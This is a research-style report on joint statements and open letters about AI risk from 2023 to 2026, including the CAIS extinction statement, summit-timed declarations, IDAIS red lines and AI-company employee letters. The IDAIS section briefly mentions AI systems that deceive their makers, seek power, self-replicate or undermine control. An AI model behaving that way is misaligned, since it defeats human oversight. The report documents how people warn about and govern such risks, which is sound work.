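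LeCun was the most conspicuous absentee, because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He worked at Meta, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a missing person refused or never received the text, but Hendrycks said that CAIS had asked "many Meta employees", according to Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023), so Meta's absence was probably a choice. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, had not signed either, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*, although he had just argued in the US Senate for more AI regulation.

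Hendrycks had also invited Musk and hoped he would sign within the week. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not list Musk among its leading names, but it does list two co-founders of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023. By then the list also included Bill Gates, a US congressman and one research scientist at Meta. The launch signatories alone meet the threshold for the narrow count many times over, so these additions do not affect it.

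### Common knowledge and signing thresholds

The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted the statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten colleagues can all be worried about AI while each believes that the other nine would dismiss the concern. A published list of names corrects this belief, because all ten can read it and know that the others can too.

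Researchers who worried about extinction had some reason to expect ridicule. In *Facing ai extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) recalled that the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone on Earth, and he asked why more experts were not speaking up. He told O’Brien (2023), in *Experts: AI raises the risk of extinction*, that people used to mock him, and that scientists hesitated to speak up partly because they did not want to seem to believe in conscious or magical machines. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in the field wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers".

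An invented example shows how this kind of silence can end. Suppose ten researchers are all worried about extinction, but each will sign a statement only after seeing a certain number of other names on it. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

- The first researcher signs alone, the second needs one name and joins her, and the third needs two and joins them. The fourth needs four names but sees only three, so he stays out. Everyone after him needs at least as many, and the list stops at three. An outsider would conclude that 30 percent of the group is worried, when all of them are.
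- Now suppose that the organiser persuades the fourth researcher in private. The fifth sees four names and signs. The sixth and seventh need five, the eighth needs six and the ninth needs eight, so they all sign in turn. Only the tenth holds out, because she wants ten other names and there are nine.

One conversation has tripled the number of signatures, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Shortening the statement can have the same effect. If the fourth researcher was cautious because the draft demanded a pause, removing that demand might lower his threshold from four to three, and the other signatures would follow.

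The example suggests that signatures can jump without a matching jump in worry, so the length of a list is poor evidence that opinion has shifted. Outside forecasters will also find the date of such a jump hard to predict, since it can depend on whether one particular person says yes.

Real signatories cannot see a public list before launch, so they rely on what the organiser tells them. CAIS first shared its sentence with a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The sentence then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it, according to Roose. An organiser trying to get past people's thresholds would choose this order, but so would one who only wanted famous names for the press release. Most of the testimony for the mechanism comes from Hendrycks and Krueger, who both promoted the statement.

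The common-knowledge explanation also fits some signatories better than others. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their concerns only in private. But Altman had already said in an interview earlier that year that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*). Hassabis told *Time* in January 2023 that many people don't realise they are "holding dangerous material", according to a collection of quotations from the Future of Life Institute. Common knowledge may well explain why professors and ordinary employees signed, but the statement's lack of any demand was probably more important for the founders.

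### The weeks before the statement

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. He had joined the company in 2013 and said he was leaving so that he could speak freely about the harm that systems like those he had helped design might do. He also no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. According to Meyer, Hinton had previously avoided criticising any company because he worked for Google.

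CAIS may not have had to wait for Hinton to resign, since Hassabis and dozens of other Google employees signed without leaving. Roose does not say when Hinton first saw the text. Hinton's resignation probably mattered more for how the public received the statement, because it meant the famous scientist at the top of the list had no AI product to sell.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris that same month to discuss regulation. On 16 May Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for government intervention and said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". A week before CAIS released its statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI safety, similar to the agency that monitors nuclear energy. By then he had taken public positions that went further than the statement CAIS was asking him to sign.

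The launch also fell on the day the US-EU Trade and Technology Council met in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI rules. DW wrote that CAIS had published the statement to coincide with the meeting. Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, wrote only that the two had coincided. CAIS's press release does not mention the council, so the timing looks more like chance than the deliberate scheduling behind the weapons letters of 2015 to 2018.

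The pause letter is a better explanation for the statement's date than any new AI model. GPT-4 was already eleven weeks old, and Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying it or ChatGPT posed this kind of danger. Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, told Reuters that FLI's letter had made pausing a mainstream subject and that CAIS's statement did the same for extinction. Anyone who was nervous about speaking up in March could see by May that Bengio and Russell had signed a far more demanding text and kept their reputations. But the letter's effect cannot have been immediate, because on 20 April, three weeks after it came out, Krueger was still asking why experts were so quiet.

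### Did executives sign for their own benefit?

Some critics immediately suspected that the executives wanted publicity, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had already argued in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his argument the day the statement was released. Meyer thought the lack of detail strongly appealed to executives because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

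Others suspected that they wanted rules that would burden their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared these calls to those of Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got a say in how the laws were written. Altman supported licensing the makers of the largest models, and established companies can obtain licences more easily than newcomers.

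Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the accusation most bluntly that October, saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Recruiting News Network's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023) reprinted his remarks. LeCun sided with Ng but did not accuse his fellow laureates, Hinton and Bengio, of lying. According to Business Insider, he told Hinton that the two were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research.

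Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by large technology companies. Musk answered that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported both replies. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that most leading technology executives play down or dismiss the risk of extinction. The archived list partly supports this. It includes the heads of three AI laboratories, but not Sundar Pichai of Google or Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

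Old statements also count against the publicity theory. In 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind and had anything to advertise, Shane Legg wrote that nobody he had spoken to expected a practical theory of friendly AI within about ten years.

Altman's behaviour in Europe is harder to interpret. In the week before the launch, he complained that the European Union's planned AI law was over-regulation and threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU, then reversed himself within days. This makes sense if he wanted only the kind of regulation that suited OpenAI, but not if he wanted strict regulation to crush his competitors.

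Ng's version of the charge is weak, because most signatories were academics who stood to gain nothing from licences. It is much harder to dismiss the milder charge that executives refused a letter that would have stopped their most important work and, two months later, signed a sentence that required nothing of them. They could have been sincerely worried and still preferred the less demanding text. Meta's absence also fits this reading, since Meta was giving away its models and had the most to lose from fear of open-source AI. But LeCun's disbelief in the danger explains it equally well. Whatever the executives' motives, a forecaster should expect company heads to sign general warnings far more readily than specific demands.

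Critics also repeated the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. CAIS responded the following week by endorsing several proposals from researchers who study such harms, including legal liability for developers. It thought these proposals would help against both present harms and the risk of extinction.

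### The official response and a British counter-letter

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, later quoted the whole sentence in her annual address. *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of its year, claims that the statement significantly affected the thinking of leaders in the United States and Britain. The center had been more cautious in June, when it said that attitudes were changing and cited a new White House research plan that mentioned existential risk. The White House had released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement.

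The statement also met organised opposition. On 18 July the British Computer Society (BCS), the UK's professional body for information technology, published an open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". More than 1,370 people signed it, including company founders, chief executives and academics, most of them in Britain. They said AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it.

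BCS had written and circulated the letter itself. In an accompanying statement, it said it had already rejected the pause letter as unrealistic and helpful to "bad actors". By then the pause letter was almost 16 weeks old and CAIS's statement was seven weeks old, but BCS's denial of an existential threat is a more direct reply to CAIS's sentence. BCS was most likely responding to warnings made throughout that spring.

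The two sides differed less on policy than in their slogans. The signatories of the BCS letter wanted strong regulation, international cooperation and a code of conduct, and many people on CAIS's list would have agreed. The BCS signatories also wanted Britain to lead in setting professional standards for AI jobs, and the society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, called for "licensed and ethical professionals" to build and manage AI. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, so the suspicion of self-interest that critics raised about Altman applies to its letter too.

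Opponents of a warning can evidently organise their own letter within a few months, which makes joint statements harder to count. The BCS letter is a public text about AI risks with many named signatories, but they signed it to deny the largest of those risks. A forecast of "another joint statement on AI risk" therefore needs resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened) that specify whether such a reply counts.

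## Statements timed to government summits and UN meetings

A week after the extinction statement came out, Rishi Sunak's government announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). At least four groups published texts about AI risk between 24 October and the opening day.

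### The days before Bletchley Park

The earliest of these texts, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), was a research paper that read like an open letter. Its 24 authors published it on 24 October, eight days before the summit. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to register powerful models and to be ready to license or pause development of exceptionally capable ones. Until such laws existed, they wanted companies to publish "if-then commitments", in which a company says in advance what it will do if its AI turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

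The authors included three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing), the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Reuters report *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (Mukherjee, 2023) and The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) both called the paper a letter and its authors signatories. Anyone counting statements from headlines would have included it, but under the rule used here it is a paper, so neither count includes it. This is a close call because the last two authors, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, are marked as equal contributors, which suggests that they did much of the writing and that some of the famous authors were closer to signatories.

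The letter by Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed on 25 October, seven days before the summit, if the date in FLI's catalogue is right. FLI says the letter called for three US policies to address present and future harms. Its timing may therefore have had more to do with US policymaking than with the Bletchley Park summit, since President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October.

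On 31 October, one day before the summit, 19 people signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese, Western and other scientists. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the meeting. The participants recommended mandatory registration of models above a set capability level, independent audits, and "red lines" that no AI system may cross. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

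The organisers clearly had the summit in mind. Their press release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), opens with "Ahead of the highly anticipated AI Safety Summit". The participants had met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The organisers published the statement 11 days after the meeting ended, on the day before the summit, though they may have needed some of that time to collect approvals and prepare the Chinese version.

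Six of the 19 signatories had also co-written the paper of 24 October, and both texts included a call for a third of research spending to go to safety. Both came from the same network, so they are weaker evidence of widespread alarm than two unconnected statements would be.

The last of the four groups disagreed with the other three about what to fear. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, most likely published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October or 1 November, though the page has no date. The signatories accepted that anyone can abuse an openly available model, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight private control could protect society, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

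The signatories included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had both spent that autumn arguing against the extinction warnings, and Bruce Schneier, who had signed the extinction statement in May. Two serving ministers also signed, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Mozilla lists 82 leading names and 1,821 signatures in all. The statement belongs in the narrow count because LeCun has a Turing Award and the signatories were warning about risks, including those they saw in the proposed remedy.

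These texts all came too late to have much influence on what governments agreed. On the summit's first day, the UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of the most capable AI. Officials must have settled most of the wording before then. A text published a week or a day ahead is more useful for reaching journalists already assigned to the event and giving ministers something to respond to.

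### The UN General Assembly

Every September, national leaders gather in New York for the UN General Assembly, and organisers released joint statements there in both 2024 and 2025.

On 22 September 2024, 21 people signed the Manhattan Declaration after a meeting on AI at UN headquarters, according to the Centre for Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration*. Bengio sponsored it with Alondra Nelson, a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The declaration's opening sentence refers to the meeting, so the two are clearly linked. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains ten principles, including scientific cooperation across borders, research on both present and future risks, and support for UN efforts to govern AI. At least five signatories sat on the UN's own advisory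 body on AI, which may explain the text's polite tone toward the UN.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published exactly a year later, was more demanding. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that no AI system or user may cross, with robust enforcement. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who had also signed Mozilla's statement, announced the call that morning at the meeting marking the UN's 80th anniversary. Three days later, the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular forum for governments (Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

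The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI ran the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at launch. They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. According to the campaign's page, more than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

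People could sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines while disagreeing about almost everything an agreement on red lines would contain. The call offers examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but says that it does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines and leaves their definition to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably widened its appeal, as the lack of policy in the extinction statement had done.

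### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley Park provide weaker support for the pattern. The next one met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On Monday 20 May, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a revised version of the paper that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had released the previous October, with one extra author. The journal's weekly issues come out towards the end of the week, so somebody probably timed it for the summit. The new version now called for developers to prove that their systems were safe, and for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability. As a paper, and an updated one, it adds nothing to either count.

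Paris hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the fourth in February 2026. Neither produced an obvious equivalent of the texts published before Bletchley Park, although smaller or local statements could easily have gone unnoticed. FLI's catalogue has no letter dated near the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits, but it also omits the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which FLI organised, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that no letter was published.

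Experts who might have written an open letter for these summits had less need of one by then, because they had other ways to be heard. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026 to inform the discussions in New Delhi (International AI Safety Report, 2026). The organisation AI Safety Connect also holds events at each AI summit and each General Assembly (Digital Watch, *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026).

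Summit hosts had also changed the focus of the meetings. Britain's was the AI Safety Summit, France's the AI Action Summit, and India's the AI Impact Summit. A warning about extinction suits a meeting on safety better than one on investment and development, but this is a guess, since there are only four summits to compare.

### The later IDAIS statements

After its first statement, IDAIS relied less on other people's meetings. Its participants met in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in 2026, and signed a statement each time.

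- In Beijing, 24 people proposed five red lines, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. They wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and a research head at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
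- In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies. They also wanted developers to present strong evidence of safety before releasing highly capable models, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports.
- In Shanghai, they turned to evidence that some existing systems already deceive their makers and undermine attempts to control them.
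- In London, they warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states have had (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

The Beijing meeting ended ten weeks before the Seoul summit, too early to count as timed to it, though Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, cited the meeting's red lines at the summit. The Venice meeting ended two weeks before the Manhattan Declaration. The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July, the day before the Chinese government's annual World AI Conference opened in the same city. Several participants had flown in from other continents, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

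IDAIS may have needed summits less because it arranged its own access to officials. In Beijing and Shanghai the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice to policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

All five IDAIS statements meet the narrow rule, because Bengio and Yao signed each one. They attracted much less attention than the letters of spring 2023, and some may fail the broad test. They also make the narrow count sensitive to how often one organiser publishes statements, which has been roughly every five to ten months since 2023.

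### How much could be coincidence?

There are now so many meetings about AI that almost any statement will come out near one. Within about six weeks in summer 2026, executives of frontier AI companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian in France, and the UN's new dialogue on AI governance held its first session in Geneva (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)). The London declaration came out shortly before these meetings, but Tsinghua University does not connect it with any of them.

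Suppose a statement looks timed if it comes out in the eight days before a suitable meeting. With three such meetings a year, a statement published on a random day would have about a 7 percent chance of looking timed (24 days out of 365). With twelve, the chance would be about 26 percent. Closeness to a meeting was therefore much better evidence of deliberate timing in 2023 than it is now. The table below lists other signs that the timing was deliberate.

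| Text | Meeting | Days before it opened | Other evidence of deliberate timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managing AI Risks* | Bletchley Park | 8 | None from the authors, though reporters noticed |
| First IDAIS statement | Bletchley Park | 1 | The press release mentions the summit; published 11 days after the scientists met |
| Mozilla's statement | Bletchley Park | 0 or 1 | The text mentions a "critical juncture in AI governance" |
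| Revised paper in *Science* | Seoul | 1 | Published outside the journal's weekly schedule |
| Manhattan Declaration | UN meeting on AI, 2024 | 0 | The text names the meeting |
| Call for AI Red Lines | UN anniversary meeting, 2025 | 0 | A signatory announced it at the meeting |

There is strong evidence that the first IDAIS statement and the two UN statements were timed to coincide with meetings. For the other three, the evidence is mostly their dates. Even where the timing was deliberate, the meeting explains only why a statement appeared in a particular week. Bengio, who signed five of the six texts, had been signing warnings since 2015 and would probably have found another occasion to do so.

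### Why governments obtain pledges

Governments also obtained pledges from companies during this period. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their plans by the next summit, in France.

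The most recent pledge is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, *‘Robust Internal Control’*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

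A government hosting a summit wants a result to announce by the time it ends. The government controls the invitations and can threaten AI companies with regulation or offer them a say in the rules. The companies have the authority to promise to test a model or hire an auditor, and a voluntary promise restricts them less than a law would. At Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) presents the outcome as a shared recognition. Because every company present has to accept the wording, such statements will rarely describe any of them as reckless.

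Scientists outside the companies can't promise anything about how the companies will behave. But they can offer their judgement and reputations without the companies' consent, so they can easily ask for things that companies resist. For example, the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety appeared in two of the texts published before Bletchley Park but not in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul commitments did resemble the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues had requested seven months earlier. But Anthropic had published a policy of that kind in September 2023, before the paper came out, so the scientists may have been asking for something the industry was already starting to do.

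The division depends more on the role in which people sign than on who they are. Zaremba of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton of Anthropic all signed the call for red lines as individuals. Their employers did not sign it, although all three companies joined the pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026. Zhipu is an exception, since it joined the Seoul commitments and later signed the call under its new name, Z.ai. The call's organisers cite the Seoul commitments as proof that AI companies already accept the need for red lines.

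## Letters by AI company employees, 2024 to early 2026

Between 2024 and early 2026, three open letters in which AI company employees challenged their own employers attracted wide attention. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" was about whistleblowing. A later letter supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. "We Will Not Be Divided" was about military uses of AI. Several AI company employees also signed the Call for AI Red Lines, but they were asking governments to act.

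| Letter | Published | Grievance | Deadline | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | 4 June 2024 | Contracts and threats that discouraged staff from criticising their employers | None | Probably the signatories |
| SB 1047 letter | 9 September 2024 | Severe risks from powerful models, without a law requiring safeguards | 30 September, for the governor's decision | Unclear |
| We Will Not Be Divided | 26 February 2026 | Pressure from the US defence department to lift limits on surveillance and weapons | 27 February, for Anthropic's answer | People outside the two companies |

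### What employees know and what they risk

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. It says the companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

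But employees have usually promised to keep the same information confidential. The Right to Warn letter contains no inside information about any model. Readers have to infer from the signatures that people who have seen the evidence are worried.

Employees who sign also risk more than professors do, because they can lose their jobs and sometimes their equity, the shares or options that form part of their pay. This risk makes an employee's signature stronger evidence of real concern. It also keeps lists short, so a short list is poor evidence that most colleagues disagree.

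### A Right to Warn, June 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees either sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had removed the provision from recent exit documents, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. OpenAI had also just disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, left and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

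About two weeks after Vox's report, 13 current and former employees asked all companies building advanced AI to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding pay or equity that someone has already earned.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
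3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request went furthest, but the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks that concerned them, which ranged from misinformation to human extinction.

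Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Five were current employees and eight were former ones. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. His earlier job at Anthropic is the only visible link to that company, although InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* describes Anthropic workers as signatories too.

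The letter had no deadline, and press attention to OpenAI is the most likely reason for its timing. The signatories are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who started it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are listed separately as endorsers. The letter is in the narrow count because their names were on it at publication. Under a stricter rule that ignored endorsers, it would be in the broad count only.

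OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024), it also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety staff. Neither clearly provides the route to regulators and an independent organisation that the letter requested.

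OpenAI had dropped its condition on departing employees before the letter came out, so Vox's reporting deserves more credit for that change than the letter does. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, welcomed the change but wrote on X that employees might still fear being fired and sued. He said OpenAI had historically used its joining agreements to threaten people with losing vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality.

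### The SB 1047 letter, September 2024

Three months later, on 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter supporting California's SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The state legislature had passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. The bill contained some of the whistleblower protections that the Right to Warn signatories had wanted companies to adopt voluntarily.

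They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said companies could feasibly test for these dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI opposed the bill because it said the bill would slow innovation, so the OpenAI employees who signed were publicly contradicting their company.

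Some of the best-known signatories risked less by signing. Hinton had left Google and Leike had left OpenAI. Rob Keele was head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI, but Musk supported the bill. The letter is in the narrow count because Hinton signed it.

Newsom's deadline is a good explanation for the letter's date, because other supporters wrote to him at the same time. Academics including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had backed the bill the week before. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024) reported on the actors' letter two weeks later. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* mentions a letter opposing the bill by Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress. All these letters were tied to the same deadline, so they are not independent signs of alarm.

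It is less clear who organised the employees. The bill's sponsors may have encouraged the letter, since they later listed the employees as part of a coalition with academics, artists and unions, in a release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. They described the signatories as "120+ employees at frontier AI companies", although some had already left.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. So many people had lobbied him by then that the letter's effect can't be isolated.

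### We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026

In early 2026, the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday 27 February to agree and threatened to label it a "supply-chain risk" if it refused. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies.

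The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. On the Thursday, employees of both companies published a letter urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. They believed officials were exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety had made a similar argument about common knowledge for its extinction statement, but in this case the people who needed to know each other's position worked for competing companies.

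The organisers did not work for Google or OpenAI, and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that every signature came from a verified current employee, and that about half the signatories withheld their names from the public. Verifying employment avoided the pause letter's problem with fake signatures, but outsiders have to trust the organisers about the anonymous half.

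More than 200 people had signed by Thursday evening. The total passed 360 as the Friday deadline approached (Silberling, 2026, *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*) and was close to 900 by 10 March (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Most signatories whose employer was reported in the first days worked for Google. The Google signatories were a tiny share of the nearly 200,000 employees of its parent company, Alphabet, though many of those employees have nothing to do with AI.

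### Why the request was narrow

The signatories asked their managers to keep refusing two uses that Anthropic had already refused, so no company would have had to take a position alone. They did not ask for an end to military work. As with the extinction statement, asking for less made the letter easier to sign, which suited its purpose of showing that employees of rival companies agreed.

A separate petition inside Google provides more direct evidence of this trade-off. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the company, gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures in a day or two on a request to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner first posted about the dispute in an internal discussion channel, then privately approached the people who had reacted with a heart.

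Many who signed Turner's petition opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but they asked for limits only on surveillance of Americans, "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner later regretted giving up part of what they wanted before negotiations began.

### Is it a statement on AI risk?

There are two reasons to leave "We Will Not Be Divided" out of the counts. It was about a contract dispute, so someone could sign it because they disliked government coercion, even if they didn't think AI was especially dangerous. It also resembles a petition, because no selected group of signatories heads the list.

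The letter belongs in the broad count. Its signatories objected to AI killing people without human oversight, which is much the same concern as in the weapons letters of 2015 and 2017, and those are in the counts. It qualifies as a joint statement because, unlike a petition open to anyone, only verified employees could sign it, and a couple of hundred people from two companies did so within days. It does not belong in the narrow count because reports from the launch mention no leading scientist or executive among the signatories.

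The rules exclude some similar letters. In May 2024, about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts. The letter was internal and became known only when *Time* reported it that August, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Turner's petition was also internal. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a public letter about the company's use of AI, but a joint statement needs named signatories, and Fortune (2025) describes them all as unnamed.

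### What the companies did

On the day of the deadline, Altman told employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the department. OpenAI claimed the deal protected the same limits, but Nolan wrote that the company had seemingly accepted terms Anthropic had rejected.

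Google's managers had assured Turner the company would not sign an "all lawful use" agreement. In late April it signed one for "any lawful government purpose", just after more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. The contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers this wording non-binding. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI and Google among eight companies supplying AI for classified networks.

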